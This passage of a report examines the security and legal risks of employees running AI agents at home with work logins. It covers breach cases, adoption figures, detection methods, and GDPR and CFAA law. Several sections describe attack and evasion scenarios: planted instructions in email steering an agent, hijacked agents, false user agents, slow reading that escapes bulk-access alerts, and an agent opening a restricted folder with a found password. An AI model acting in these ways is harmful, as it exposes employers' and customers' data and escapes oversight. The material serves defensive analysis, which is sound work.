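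From there the attacker gained administrator rights, which alerted Cisco's security team, and reached the servers that manage network logins. The attacker took the contents of one employee's online storage folder, which Cisco considered not sensitive, and employees' login data. Cisco found no evidence of access to critical systems such as product development. After Cisco removed the attacker and reset everyone's password, the attacker spent weeks trying to get back in, mainly by guessing that employees had changed only one character of their old passwords.

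During those weeks the attacker first used services that hide a connection's origin, had limited success, and switched to home internet addresses. A hijacked agent in the employee's home would have provided a better disguise, because the attacker's connections would have come from the employee's own address.

Okta, which sells sign-in services to other companies, was breached in 2023. Bradbury (2023), Okta's chief security officer, reports in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on an Okta-managed laptop. The employee's Google account had saved the password of a service account, a login meant for a system rather than a person. Bradbury considers a compromise of that Google account or of the employee's personal device the most likely explanation, but the exact route is unproven.

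The attacker used the service account to open support files belonging to 134 customers. Some of the files were recordings of browser traffic that contained session tokens, which the attacker used to take over the sessions of five customers.

Okta shut the account down 18 days after a customer, 1Password, first reported suspicious activity on 29 September. Okta initially suspected that 1Password had fallen for malware or phishing. Its investigators also searched the logs for files opened through support cases, but the intruder had opened files from the list of files, which leaves a different record. They found the intruder's activity only after another customer, BeyondTrust, gave them an internet address to search for. An employer without such observant customers could take much longer to notice a stolen login.

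Okta has since blocked personal Google profiles in Chrome on its laptops. It also makes administrators sign in again when their network changes. The sign-in rule helps against a thief who uses a copied session from another network, but not against a hijacked agent that uses the employee's session at home, because the network stays the same.

### Old logins: Snowflake's customers

Snowflake stores and analyzes large amounts of data for other companies. Starting in April 2024 or earlier, criminals signed in to the accounts of more than 100 of its customers, copied their data, and demanded money or offered the data for sale, according to a statement in Computer Weekly by Charles Carmakal of the security firm Mandiant. Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organizations that might have been exposed.

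Infostealer malware had taken the logins, "often from personal computers", as Carmakal put it, and some infections dated back to 2020. SecurityWeek reports that about 80% of the accounts the criminals used had previously had credentials exposed. TechTarget quotes Mandiant's finding that the affected accounts didn't require a second factor, that many passwords hadn't changed for as long as four years, and that no customer had limited sign-ins to trusted networks. Requiring a second factor, changing passwords or limiting sign-ins to trusted networks would each have stopped many of the thefts.

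Some of the infected computers belonged to contractors, who also used them for games or pirated software. Duo's *Mandiant 165 Snowflake customers potentially exposed in wider campaign* quotes Mandiant's researchers warning that one contractor's laptop can give an attacker access to several client organizations, often with administrator rights. The theft at Context.ai that let an attacker reach Vercel also exposed many organizations at once, but there the attacker had to break into a company. A contractor who connects several clients' accounts to one agent run at home would put a similar collection of logins in a single household.

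Mandiant mostly blames the customers' settings. Snowflake had an interest in that conclusion, and its service had let customers log in without a second factor.

### The five cases side by side

The table's last column is a judgment about what would have happened if the employee or contractor had been running an always-on agent on the computer involved or had connected one to the Google account.

| Case | First foothold | What it held | Missing control | What an always-on agent would have changed |
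|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastPass, 2022 | An engineer's home computer, through a media program | The master password, once the engineer typed it | A rule that only managed devices can open the company vault | Little, unless the agent had its own login to the vault. With that, the intruders might not have needed the keylogger |
| Disney, 2024 | An employee's home computer, through a fake AI tool | A password manager and a logged-in Slack session | A second factor on the password manager and a device check on Slack | The hacker could also have taken the agent's tokens and its transcripts of work chats |
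| Cisco, 2022 | A personal Google account | The employee's Cisco password | A block on syncing work passwords and a limit on registering unknown devices | An agent reading that account's email could have received planted instructions, and a VPN connection on its computer could have replaced the phone calls |
| Okta, 2023 | Probably a personal Google account or device | The password of a service account | A block on personal browser profiles on work laptops | If the agent's browser used the same Google account, another computer would have held the password |
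| Snowflake's customers, 2024 | Infostealers, often on personal computers | Logins, some of them years old | A second factor, regular password changes and limits on where people can sign in from | Infostealers could also have copied tokens that work without a second factor |

None of these accounts describes an attacker crossing the home Wi-Fi to break into a work laptop. The Cisco attacker did use the company VPN, but signed in from other devices with a stolen password. The Disney case is less clear, because the quoted reporting doesn't include how the hacker reached the employee's work computer. The cases fit the earlier comparison of network routes, in which a login on the wrong computer was a greater danger than a shared network.

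### How often unmanaged computers hold work logins

Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* examined data that infostealers had copied from infected computers. The sample included more than 33,000 sets of data, according to Flare's *The Rising Role of Stolen Credentials in Cybercrime*. Of the infected computers with corporate logins in their data, 46% were unmanaged and held both personal and business credentials. Of all the infected computers, 30% appeared to be company devices.

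The 46% is a share of computers, so it doesn't measure what share of stolen logins came from unmanaged devices or what share of breaches began on them. Not all of these computers belonged to employees. Verizon thinks most were probably either part of a BYOD program or company computers used against the rules.

The figure also doesn't show whether unmanaged computers are more likely to get infected than managed ones. If about 46% of all computers with work logins were unmanaged, the two kinds would be equally likely to get infected, but if only 10% were, the unmanaged ones would be far more likely. The figure does show that criminals regularly get work logins from computers that employers don't manage.

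The key findings of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) give no new share for unmanaged devices. *What the Verizon DBIR tells us about how breaches happen in 2026* (Orlando, 2026) has the nearest figure from that edition, which is that 54% of the devices in the logs of access brokers, criminals who sell ways into companies, had at least one infostealer. This figure doesn't separate home computers from company ones. SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) adds that 44% of what the brokers offer is VPN logins, and that access to an ordinary account costs about $700.

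Stolen logins have become a less common way in. In the 2026 edition, attackers started with a software flaw in 31% of breaches and with a stolen or guessed login in 13%, down from 22% a year earlier. Orlando explains that part of the fall comes from a new category, without which the figure would have been 16%. Home computers can account for only some of the breaches that started with a login. However, attackers used credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, often after getting in another way.

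The 2026 edition also links credential theft to ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. According to SpyCloud, 73% of ransomware victims had an infostealer infection or a leaked login in the year before the attack, and half of those had one in the 95 days before it. Orlando, of the security company Push Security, reads this as evidence that the thefts cause the attacks. That is possible, but small organizations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year and larger ones 20, so a company would often have one in the three months before an attack even if the two were unrelated.

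SpyCloud's own data for 2025 covers 13.2 million infostealer infections, with an average of 50 credentials each. About 40% were on computers with antivirus or similar protection. Many home computers have antivirus, as the Disney employee's did, so this figure doesn't show how many of the infected computers were managed by employers. SpyCloud also found 6.2 million credentials and tokens for AI tools circulating among criminals. Many are probably for ordinary chatbot accounts, but criminals already have a supply of the kind of key that agents store. SpyCloud sells a service that looks for stolen logins, so it benefits if companies worry about them.

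Nearly all of Verizon's 2026 data predates OpenClaw, so the figures can serve as a baseline for the risk from home computers before agents became common. They can't show what risk agents have added.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

The comparison with AI agents works best for stored logins. At LastPass the intruders had to wait for an engineer to type a password, and at Cisco the attacker spent days on the phone to get past the second factor. An always-on agent needs credentials that work when nobody is there, so a thief who copies them can often skip both steps. When an infostealer is found on a personal computer, the training organization SANS recommends changing every login that has been used on it. On an agent's computer, that includes every token the owner has given the agent, and the owner may not remember them all.

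It matters less that the agent's computer is always on, because an infostealer needs to run only once. The Snowflake logins still worked years after the infection. Leaving the computer on mainly helps an attacker who wants to steer the agent rather than copy its logins.

All five attackers used ordinary methods, such as a software flaw, a fake download, persuasive phone calls or mass-distributed malware, so the cases provide no evidence about prompt injection. People also used the infected computers in the LastPass and Disney cases, and some of the contractors' laptops, for media, downloads or games, so a separate computer for the agent would be less exposed to attacks of this kind.

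The attackers in these five breaches succeeded without agents, so banning agents would have prevented none of them. The employers needed controls on the accounts, and some of those controls would also limit an agent. Allowing the company vault to open only on managed devices, for example, would block both a thief and an agent running on a home computer. A second factor and regular password changes would have helped Snowflake's customers a lot, but they do less against an agent whose tokens keep working despite both. An employer that fixes only the weaknesses in these cases could therefore still be exposed to an agent that an employee has connected by clicking Allow.

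These cases can't show how common such breaches are, because they were selected for involving a personal computer or account and had to be publicly known. LastPass, Okta and Cisco sell security or networking products, and their customers expected an explanation. The attackers drew attention to the other breaches by publishing or selling data. A small firm whose VPN password is stolen from its bookkeeper's home computer faces less outside pressure to explain what happened.

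## How many employees run these agents, and can employers tell?

Nobody has published a reliable count of employees who run an AI agent at home and connect it to work accounts. Security companies have published several similar figures, but most count companies with at least one user, and some cover only vendor-hosted agents. An employer can find an agent on a company laptop fairly easily, but is much less likely to find one on a computer at an employee's home.

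### "One in five"

The best-known figure comes from Token Security, which sells software that finds AI agents and controls what they can reach. Balilti (2026), in *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk*, reported that 22% of the company's customers had employees actively using Clawdbot, the name under which OpenClaw first became widely known. The researchers found this in less than a week. The page is now dated 14 October 2026, but Tarre (2026), in *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks*, reported the same figure on 29 January. The figure therefore dates from the first weeks of the software's popularity, when the project had about 60,000 GitHub stars, less than a sixth of its August total. The share today could be much higher.

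The 22% is the share of customer companies where at least one employee uses OpenClaw, so a company with one user counts the same as a company with 500. Tarre reported this correctly, but Business of Tech (2026), a news service for IT providers, wrote that "about 22% of employees at customer companies" were using the software.

A short calculation shows how far apart the two readings are. Suppose every customer has 1,000 employees, and each employee has the same probability p of using the software, regardless of what colleagues do. The probability that one employee doesn't use it is 1 − p, and the probability that none of the 1,000 does is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The probability of at least one user is whatever remains, and Token Security's figure sets that at 0.22:

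1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.22

If 22% of companies with 1,000 employees have at least one user, and each employee has the same independent chance p of being one, then (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ is 0.78 and p is about 0.025%, or one employee in 4,000. A hundred such companies would have about 25 users among their 100,000 employees, compared with 22,000 if 22% of employees used the software.

If 22% of employees really used OpenClaw, then even among companies with only 20 staff, just 0.7% would have no user (0.78²⁰). Nearly every customer would have had at least one user, so Token Security would have reported a figure close to 100%.

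The result depends heavily on the size of the companies, which Balilti doesn't give.

| Employees at each company | Share of employees that would produce the 22% | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25% | 1 in 400 |
| 1,000 | 0.025% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025% | 1 in 40,000 |

The estimate above also makes the crude assumption that employees decide independently. People show new tools to their colleagues, so a company with one user probably has several. If each of the 22% of companies had ten users among 1,000 employees, 0.22% of all employees would be users, about nine times the estimate. For companies of that size, the published figure alone is consistent with anything from 0.022% of employees (one user at each affected company) to 22% (everyone at each affected company), although the low end is far more plausible because the tool was only a few weeks old.

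Token Security can't have found every agent, so the true share among the companies it checked was probably higher than 22%. But companies that buy software for finding AI agents may have more technical staff than most, which would make the figure too high for companies in general.

Data on ordinary AI tools show the same gap between the share of companies where a tool is found and the share of employees who use it. Nudge Security, which sells software for overseeing the online services that employees use, found OpenAI's products in 96.0% of organizations and the agent tools Manus in 22%, Lindy in 11% and Agent.ai in 8%. TMCnet (2026) carried its announcement in February. In the same month, only about 35% of employees used any online generative AI application, according to Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026). The two firms have different customers, so the comparison is rough,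 but nearly every organization can have a product that most of its employees don't use.

### Counts from company computers

Bitdefender, which sells security software, has direct evidence that employees install OpenClaw on work machines. Its *Technical Advisory* (2026) reports that data from business customers shows employees putting "hundreds of AI agents directly onto corporate machines". The advisory doesn't say how many machines Bitdefender monitors, so readers can't calculate what share of them have agents. If the data covered a million computers, 500 agents would be one for every 2,000 computers.

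CrowdStrike's figures are much larger but give an employer even less information about agents. By March, its security software had detected more than 1,800 AI applications, with nearly 160 million instances, across its customers, according to Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Redefines Cybersecurity Architecture for Autonomous AI* (2026). The total covers AI applications of every kind, and one person can account for many instances. CrowdStrike's February guide to finding OpenClaw does not give the number of customers that had it.

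Cyberhaven's report is more useful as a model because it measures the share of employees who use AI tools. Cyberhaven sells software that tracks how company data moves. Among its customers, 37.7% of employees used online generative AI applications in June 2026, and 55.5% of developers used AI coding assistants. At companies with 100 to 1,500 staff, 42.3% of employees used the online applications, compared with 31.5% at larger companies. Cyberhaven attributes the difference to lighter oversight and faster purchasing. If that is right, unapproved agents may also be more common at smaller companies. The report has no figure for OpenClaw.

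### Muse and Dots

Vendor-hosted agents have the fastest growth on record. Jazz Security found that Meta's Muse "touched corporate data" at 6% of companies on its launch day and at 39% within six weeks, according to Lorica. OpenAI's Dots reached 18% in two weeks. Jazz sells data loss prevention (DLP) software, which tries to stop confidential data from leaving a company. *AI-powered DLP gets a second act with Jazz and CrowdStrike* (Villamil, 2026) describes how such products are shifting from fixed rules to judging the context.

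These figures are more relevant to employers than a count of installations, because someone can install an agent and never connect it to anything from work. They are still shares of companies rather than employees. Under the same assumptions as before, 39% of companies with 1,000 staff would correspond to about one employee in 2,000.

Muse kept spreading after security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in its Mac app on 21 September, less than two weeks after the launch. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that malware already running on a Mac could use the flaw to take over the owner's Muse session, and that Meta fixed it within a day. Either few employees heard about the flaw or it didn't put them off.

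Dots launched on 29 September and works with Slack and Microsoft Teams, as Capelouto (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*. It is part of ChatGPT, which 85% of companies had already approved, according to Lorica. In mid-November OpenAI turned it on by default for its Enterprise customers, but administrators can opt out. Jazz's two-week figure predates that change. Any later count of Dots use will combine use the employer has accepted with use it doesn't know about.

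Cequence Security, which sells protection for websites and apps, published a higher number for Muse. It found the agent in the traffic of more than half of the customers it studied within two weeks, according to The Datatech Times' *Cequence finds Meta's Muse AI agent bypassing security at scale* (2026). This seems to count Muse's visits to the customers' own services, such as when a member of the public asks it to book a hotel room, so a hotel chain could be counted even if none of its employees use Muse. The 2.5 million downloads in 13 days that Columbus cites from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use, don't measure employee use either, because they include downloads by anyone for any purpose.

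### Surveys and personal accounts

In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 52% of employees admitted to using AI tools without approval, often through personal accounts, while 90% of the executives surveyed were confident that they could see which AI tools their organization used. Okta benefits commercially when executives doubt this, but the gap is wide enough that many of them are probably overconfident. The 52% figure doesn't measure how many employees run agents, because someone who once pasted an email into a free chatbot gives the same answer as someone whose agent reads the company mailbox every hour.

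Other firms count conversations. Akamai, which is buying the browser security company LayerX, cites LayerX data showing that 47.11% of AI conversations at companies go through personal identities rather than company accounts. Heavy users are counted many times in this figure, and conversations in personal accounts may be unrelated to work. In a seven-week study ending in April, Harmonic Security tried to separate work from personal use by having a language model classify each conversation as personal, business or ambiguous, according to SecurityBrief US.

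These figures show that a lot of work already passes through AI accounts that employers don't control. People who use these accounts for work seem the most likely to connect an agent too, but none of the studies followed them to see whether they did.

### What an employer can find

Searching company computers is the most dependable method. Bitdefender's software can look for any running program with "openclaw" in its name. CrowdStrike's removal tool checks more places, including installed packages, background services and the settings folders in each user's home directory. One of those folders, .clawdbot, uses the software's earlier name, so a search for "openclaw" alone could miss a copy that an employee installed in January and never updated.

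These searches should also find OpenClaw's node software on a work laptop, even when the gateway runs at home, so the employer has a good chance of detecting the most direct network route.

CrowdStrike also records when a company computer looks up the address openclaw.ai. This is a weaker sign, because an employee who only reads about the software looks up the same address.

A vendor-hosted agent can leave traces on a company computer too. Meta, for example, has offered a Mac app for Muse since 17 September. With the user's permission, the app can read local files, messages, notes and the calendar, and it keeps running after the user closes its window (Columbus). An employer could find the app on a managed Mac, but an employee who uses Muse only on a private phone installs nothing on the company computer.

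To find an agent running on home hardware, an employer has to check employees' work accounts. The administrator's list of connected apps works wherever the agent runs. An app with one user and permission to read a whole mailbox is worth asking the user about, although a developer's test project can look the same. Balilti also recommends checking the tokens connected to Slack, Teams and email.

The list leaves out API keys that employees create. Columbus points out that to find these keys, security teams need records of who created them and each service's audit logs. In the example household, the calendar permission would appear in Google's list, and the repository token would appear only in the repository's own records. If the agent used the employee's signed-in browser, its access would appear in neither.

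### Sign-ins, user agents and unusual behavior

Sign-in records show the internet address behind each login. A vendor-hosted agent, or an OpenClaw gateway on a rented server, normally connects from a data center, which stands out for an employee who works from home. Balilti advises companies to watch for connections from infrastructure linked to the software. An agent run at home uses the household's own address, so sign-in records usually won't reveal it. It may show up when the account is active from home while the employee is in the office, but a phone or tablet left at home produces the same pattern.

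Programs also send a short description of themselves, called a user agent, when they contact a website. A simple script may send an unfamiliar one that an administrator can search for, but software can be set to send any description. HUMAN Security's *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* reports that a significant portion of the requests that claimed to come from the web crawlers of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity came from somewhere else. HUMAN Security sells defenses against bots, and crawlers are not personal agents, but personal agents can send false descriptions in the same way. An agent that operates its owner's real Chrome doesn't need a false description, because Chrome sends its usual one.

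The remaining way to detect an agent is by its behavior. An agent asked to summarize a year of email may open thousands of messages in a few minutes, which no person does. A rule that flags bulk reading could catch this, and it would also catch a thief with a stolen token. It would miss an agent that reads a little at a time, as the Grok Bots in NewCore's test did. An employee probably makes more requests in a morning than one of those bots made unprompted in a day. Activity at 3 a.m. isn't much of a clue either, since phones check for new mail all night.

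False alarms are also a problem while agents are rare. Suppose a rule catches every employee who runs an agent and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one employee in 4,000 runs an agent, the rule wrongly flags about 40 people for each one it catches. If 1% of employees run one, about half of the people flagged have an agent.

### What stays out of sight

An employee's home computer doesn't run the employer's software, and privacy law limits how far the employer may inspect it. In an example from Balilti, an employee connects an agent on a personal laptop to the company's Slack and to WhatsApp, then asks over WhatsApp, from anywhere, for last quarter's revenue. The agent searches Slack, reads the documents and replies on WhatsApp. The employer's data loss prevention software never handles the reply. At most, Slack's records show that the employee's account, or an app connected to it, read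 some messages.

So even an employer that notices the connection can't tell what the agent has kept, which skills it has installed or which AI company receives the text. It also can't tell whether the employee or an intruder is giving the instructions.

Columbus found no administrator's console or log export for Muse that would give the employer this information, and Meta had not answered a request for comment when the article appeared. In one of VentureBeat's tests, Muse added a row to a Google Sheet in nine seconds. VentureBeat used a personal account, so the test couldn't show whether a company's controls would have detected the change.

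An employer can also ask its staff, which costs little and can reveal agents that don't appear in any log. Employees will answer less honestly if they expect to be punished, for instance after a company ban.

### How far the counts apply to agents at home

| Source of the count | What it covers | Could it include agents on home hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Balilti | Token Security's customers with at least one OpenClaw user | Yes, but there is no separate figure for them |
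| Bitdefender | OpenClaw on company machines | No |
| Security Boulevard, on CrowdStrike | All AI applications that CrowdStrike's software detects on customers' systems | Very unlikely |
| Lorica, on Jazz | Companies where Muse or Dots touched company data | No, because both are vendor-hosted |
| The Datatech Times, on Cequence | Muse in the traffic of Cequence's customers | No, because Muse is vendor-hosted |
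| Okta | Employees who admit to unapproved use of any AI tool | Yes, but mixed with every other AI tool |

Token Security's is the only count of OpenClaw use that could include many agents running at home. Its product looks for OpenClaw on company computers and for OpenClaw connections to company accounts, which can come from a home computer. Balilti describes OpenClaw as running on unmanaged personal devices, but doesn't report how many of the users the researchers found ran it on such devices.

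Token Security could improve the figure by publishing data it may already have: the number of users, the number of employees, and separate counts for agents found on company devices and those seen only through an account. The separate counts would give a minimum for agents run at home, since some use keys or browser sessions that don't appear in the lists.

A company could estimate how many employees such a count misses by asking volunteers to run agents at home, with access to harmless test data, and seeing how many of them its security team finds without being told who they are. If the team found two out of ten, the true number of employees running agents would be roughly five times the number it normally detects, provided the volunteers connected their agents in the ways other employees do.

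An anonymous survey of randomly chosen employees would reach people who can't be identified from logs. It would need separate questions about whether they run an agent, on whose hardware, with which work accounts and with whose approval. If 1% of employees ran such an agent, the survey would need about 1,500 people to measure that to within half a percentage point. If the true figure were one in 4,000, a survey of 40,000 people would include only about ten users, and people who ticked the wrong box could easily outnumber them. For a tool that rare, counts of connected accounts would work better. Either measurement would need repeating every few months, because Muse went from 6% to 39% of companies in six weeks.

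## What do the law and official guidance already require?

The binding rules that apply to an agent on an employee's home computer predate these agents and put most of the duties on the employer. In 2026, cyber agencies and privacy regulators have published advice about agents, some of it for private individuals, but it creates no legal duties. An employee who connects an agent to work accounts against company policy may be fired, but recent US court decisions make it unlikely that breaking the policy is also a computer crime.

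### Official advice on agents

*Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw*, a case study published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) on 14 May 2026, recommends practices for individuals and companies. IMDA says users "can consider adopting" them, so ignoring them breaks no law. It advises individuals not to use OpenClaw for financial transactions or sensitive personal data, and advises everyone to keep it off main work or personal devices that hold sensitive data.

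IMDA expects stronger safeguards from companies than from people experimenting on their own. The agent in the example household fits both cases, because the employee set it up as a private experiment and then let it read the company's chat. The employee followed IMDA's advice to use a separate computer, but this protects the family's laptop more than the employer's messages. IMDA also recommends giving an agent its own accounts, which would rule out using the employee's work login.

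Hong Kong's privacy office, PCPD (2026), issued an alert to organizations and the public on 16 March. It covers agents on people's own devices and recommends granting only the access a task needs, without administrator rights. PCPD published guidance on agents and personal data on 25 August. The Hong Kong government also told its departments not to install OpenClaw, according to The Star's *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw* (2026). The government gave that instruction as an employer, and private companies don't have to follow it.

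The Dutch data protection authority warned users and organizations against OpenClaw and similar experimental systems on 12 February. It advised keeping such software off systems with sensitive or confidential data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI*. That would include a home computer that holds work email. China's national cyber emergency team, CNCERT, warned in March about OpenClaw's weak default settings and extensive permissions, according to ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026). IMDA's reference list records Chinese security guidance from 23 March for users, cloud providers and developers.

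Cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US released joint guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends never giving an agent broad access, especially to sensitive data, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It is written for government, critical infrastructure and industry. An employer that follows it could hardly approve an agent that reads a whole mailbox, but the guidance isn't addressed to employees at home.

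NIST's telework guide, SP 800-46 by Souppaya and Scarfone, is also advice. NIST writes such guides for US federal agencies, and other organizations can use them voluntarily. The guide assumes that outside networks are hostile, so the assumption also covers a home network with an agent on it. A companion guide, SP 800-114, is for the teleworkers themselves.

| Who gives the advice | Whom it addresses | Does it cover an agent that a private person runs at home? |
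|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Individuals and companies | Yes |
| PCPD, in March | Organizations and the public | Yes |
| Dutch data protection authority | Users and organizations | Yes |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | No |
| NIST, in SP 800-46 | Federal agencies, and other employers voluntarily | Only as a device the employer should distrust |

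### The duty to protect personal data

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts the main duties on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. For customer records and staff files, that is the employer. Article 32 requires the controller to secure the data with measures that suit the risk, and to take steps so that staff handle it only on the controller's instructions. An employee who lets an unapproved agent read customers' messages acts outside those instructions. This doesn't automatically put the employer in breach of the law, but the employer has to show that its precautions were appropriate.

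The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so it doesn't cover an agent that only manages a family's calendar. The exemption depends on the activity, not on who owns the computer, so storing a customer list from work on a home computer doesn't exempt it. An employee who uses that list for private purposes may become legally responsible for it, along with the employer.

The GDPR also requires a contract with any company that processes personal data on the controller's behalf, and an employer is unlikely to have one covering an agent it doesn't know about. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI* (2026) adds that an unlogged agent can leave an employer unable to answer people who ask to see or delete their data. If a customer asks for deletion, the employer can delete the data from its own systems while a copy remains in the agent's transcripts.

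A controller normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the regulator. An employer that never learns of a leak from a home computer can't report it, but the regulator may later ask why the employer had no way to detect it. In its OpenClaw warning, the Dutch authority reminded organizations that its GDPR powers include suspending processing, inspecting premises and imposing fines.

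The US has no general federal equivalent. The Federal Trade Commission can treat poor data security as an unfair business practice, and some states, including New York, require reasonable safeguards for residents' personal information.

### Rules for banks, hospitals and software makers

Regulated industries have more specific duties. US banking regulators expect banks to control access to customer information and to oversee the companies that handle it for them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to manage technology risks, including those from suppliers, since January 2025. US securities firms must keep records of business communications. If a broker's agent answers a client from a private WhatsApp account, the firm may lack a record the law requires.

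Unapproved AI is already common in the financial industry. American Banker's *OpenClaw AI creates shadow IT risks for banks* cites a survey of 1,500 financial professionals in the UK, France and Germany, 65% of whom said employees used unapproved AI tools to communicate with customers. The survey came from DeepL, which sells language AI to businesses, and covered all kinds of AI tools.

US health privacy rules under HIPAA require hospitals and insurers to control access to electronic patient records and to log activity in the systems that hold them. An agent that copied records to a nurse's home computer would defeat much of that protection, because the hospital's log doesn't cover what happens to the copy. The PCI DSS security standard for card payments, by contrast, binds shops and payment companies mainly through their contracts with banks and card networks.

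These rules all apply to the organization, while the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to software makers. It requires companies that sell software in the EU to fix security flaws and report those that attackers are exploiting. Its duties take effect in stages until December 2027. Organizations that support open-source projects have lighter duties, so a foundation behind a free framework would probably have to do less than a company selling a vendor-hosted agent.

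### Do the EU AI Act and NIST's framework mandate access control?

Kaspersky's claim that the EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework "explicitly mandate strict access control for AI agents" is wrong about the NIST framework and overstates what the EU Act requires.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary, though a contract or a law could make it binding on a particular company. It lists security among the qualities of a trustworthy AI system and mentions protection against unauthorized access, but it has no separate rule for agents.

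The AI Act is binding, but it doesn't regulate agents as a category. The closest provision is Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate cybersecurity and to resist outsiders' attempts to change their behavior. An agent that sorts email and keeps a calendar isn't normally high-risk, but one that filters job applications may be, because the Act lists recruitment among the high-risk uses. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, along with most free and open-source systems that aren't high-risk.

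Kaspersky's broader claim that connecting OpenClaw to company services can break regulatory requirements is better supported. For an employer whose staff handle personal data in the EU, the requirement comes from Article 32 of the GDPR, which applies no matter what software reads the data.

### Is an agent with a valid login "unauthorized"?

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access. It allows prosecution and private lawsuits. In the example household, the employee's login is valid. If company policy forbids connecting an agent to it, the legal question is whether breaking that policy makes the access unauthorized.

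In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that a police officer didn't violate the CFAA when he used a valid login to look up a license plate for money. According to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA “Exceeds Authorized Access” Issue* (2021), people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases, but not when they open permitted information for a bad reason. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" test.

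Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* quotes two of the Court's reasons. If every breach of a computer-use policy were a crime, millions of otherwise law-abiding people would be criminals. Guilt would also depend on whether an employer had worded its policy as a limit on use or on access. The Court didn't settle how someone has to get past an access barrier for the law to apply.

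The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, applied the test to office employees in *NRA Group v. Durenleau*. An employee of a debt-collection firm was at home sick, without remote access, when an urgent licensing problem came up. The employee gave their login to a colleague, who signed in, found a spreadsheet of company passwords and emailed it to the employee's work and personal addresses. Both had broken company policy, but the court held in August 2025 that current employees with legitimate access don't violate the CFAA by breaking such policies unless they engage in "code-based hacking", according to Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025). The firm lost even though it had pointed to its VPN and firewall, according to Mondaq's *Passwords, Policies and Trade Secrets*.

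The decision has survived two challenges. The Third Circuit's October order in *NRA Group, LLC v. Durenleau* (2025) amended the opinion without changing the outcome and refused a rehearing by the full court. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 30 March 2026, according to Mealey's *High Court Denies Debt Firm’s Petition In CFAA Suit Against Ex-Workers* (2026).

Giving a login to an agent resembles giving it to a colleague, except that both people in *Durenleau* worked for the firm, while an AI company is an outsider. An older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), did involve an outsider. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, held that a platform can shut out a third party even if users willingly shared their logins with it. Continuing to access the platform after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorized access, according to Jones Day's *Authorized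 by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

In August 2026 the same court reached a different result for an AI agent. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The judges lifted an order that had blocked the assistant. They reasoned that the CFAA punishes a person who accesses a computer, and the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user was the one accessing Amazon.

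An agent run on its owner's home computer resembles Comet on the point that decided the case, because that computer contacts the calendar or chat service and the model provider only returns instructions. With a vendor-hosted agent, the provider's servers usually make the contact, and Ropes & Gray warns that this design may lead to a different result. An employer could therefore have a stronger CFAA claim against the provider of a vendor-hosted agent than against the maker of one run at home, especially if the employer had told the provider to stop, as Facebook told Power Ventures.

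The ruling is a limited guide because it concerned a shopping site and the judges described it as confined to the facts before them. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they were deciding only whether to block the assistant while the lawsuit continues, and they didn't consider whether the access was authorized. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's further attempt to restore the block.

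Users may still be liable for what an agent does even if its provider is not. In a comment on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks what legal exposure remains for users if Perplexity isn't responsible. The judges noted that Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against users. By the same reasoning, if an employee's agent is only a tool, its access is the employee's access. That access was valid, so the CFAA is unlikely to apply, but the employee has a weak excuse in a disciplinary hearing when the agent posts something confidential.

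The answer can change when the employer blocks access. An employee who copies a certificate from the work laptop so that the agent's computer passes the VPN's device check is much closer to code-based hacking. An agent that finds a colleague's password and opens a restricted folder has entered an area that is off limits. But the law requires intent, so a court would have to decide whether the employee intended what the agent did on its own. Intent is also in question if the employee leaves the company and the agent keeps using a repository token that nobody deleted. *Durenleau* protects current employees, but a former one may have forgotten that the agent was running. An outsider who hijacks the agent has no such defenses, because the company never gave them access.

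Other countries have different rules on when accessing a computer system is a crime. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems focuses on people who get past a security measure, and its preamble advises against criminal liability based only on breaking a user policy. British law may be stricter. In 1999, the country's highest court held that the Computer Misuse Act can apply to an employee who is allowed to use a system but opens records they were not assigned.

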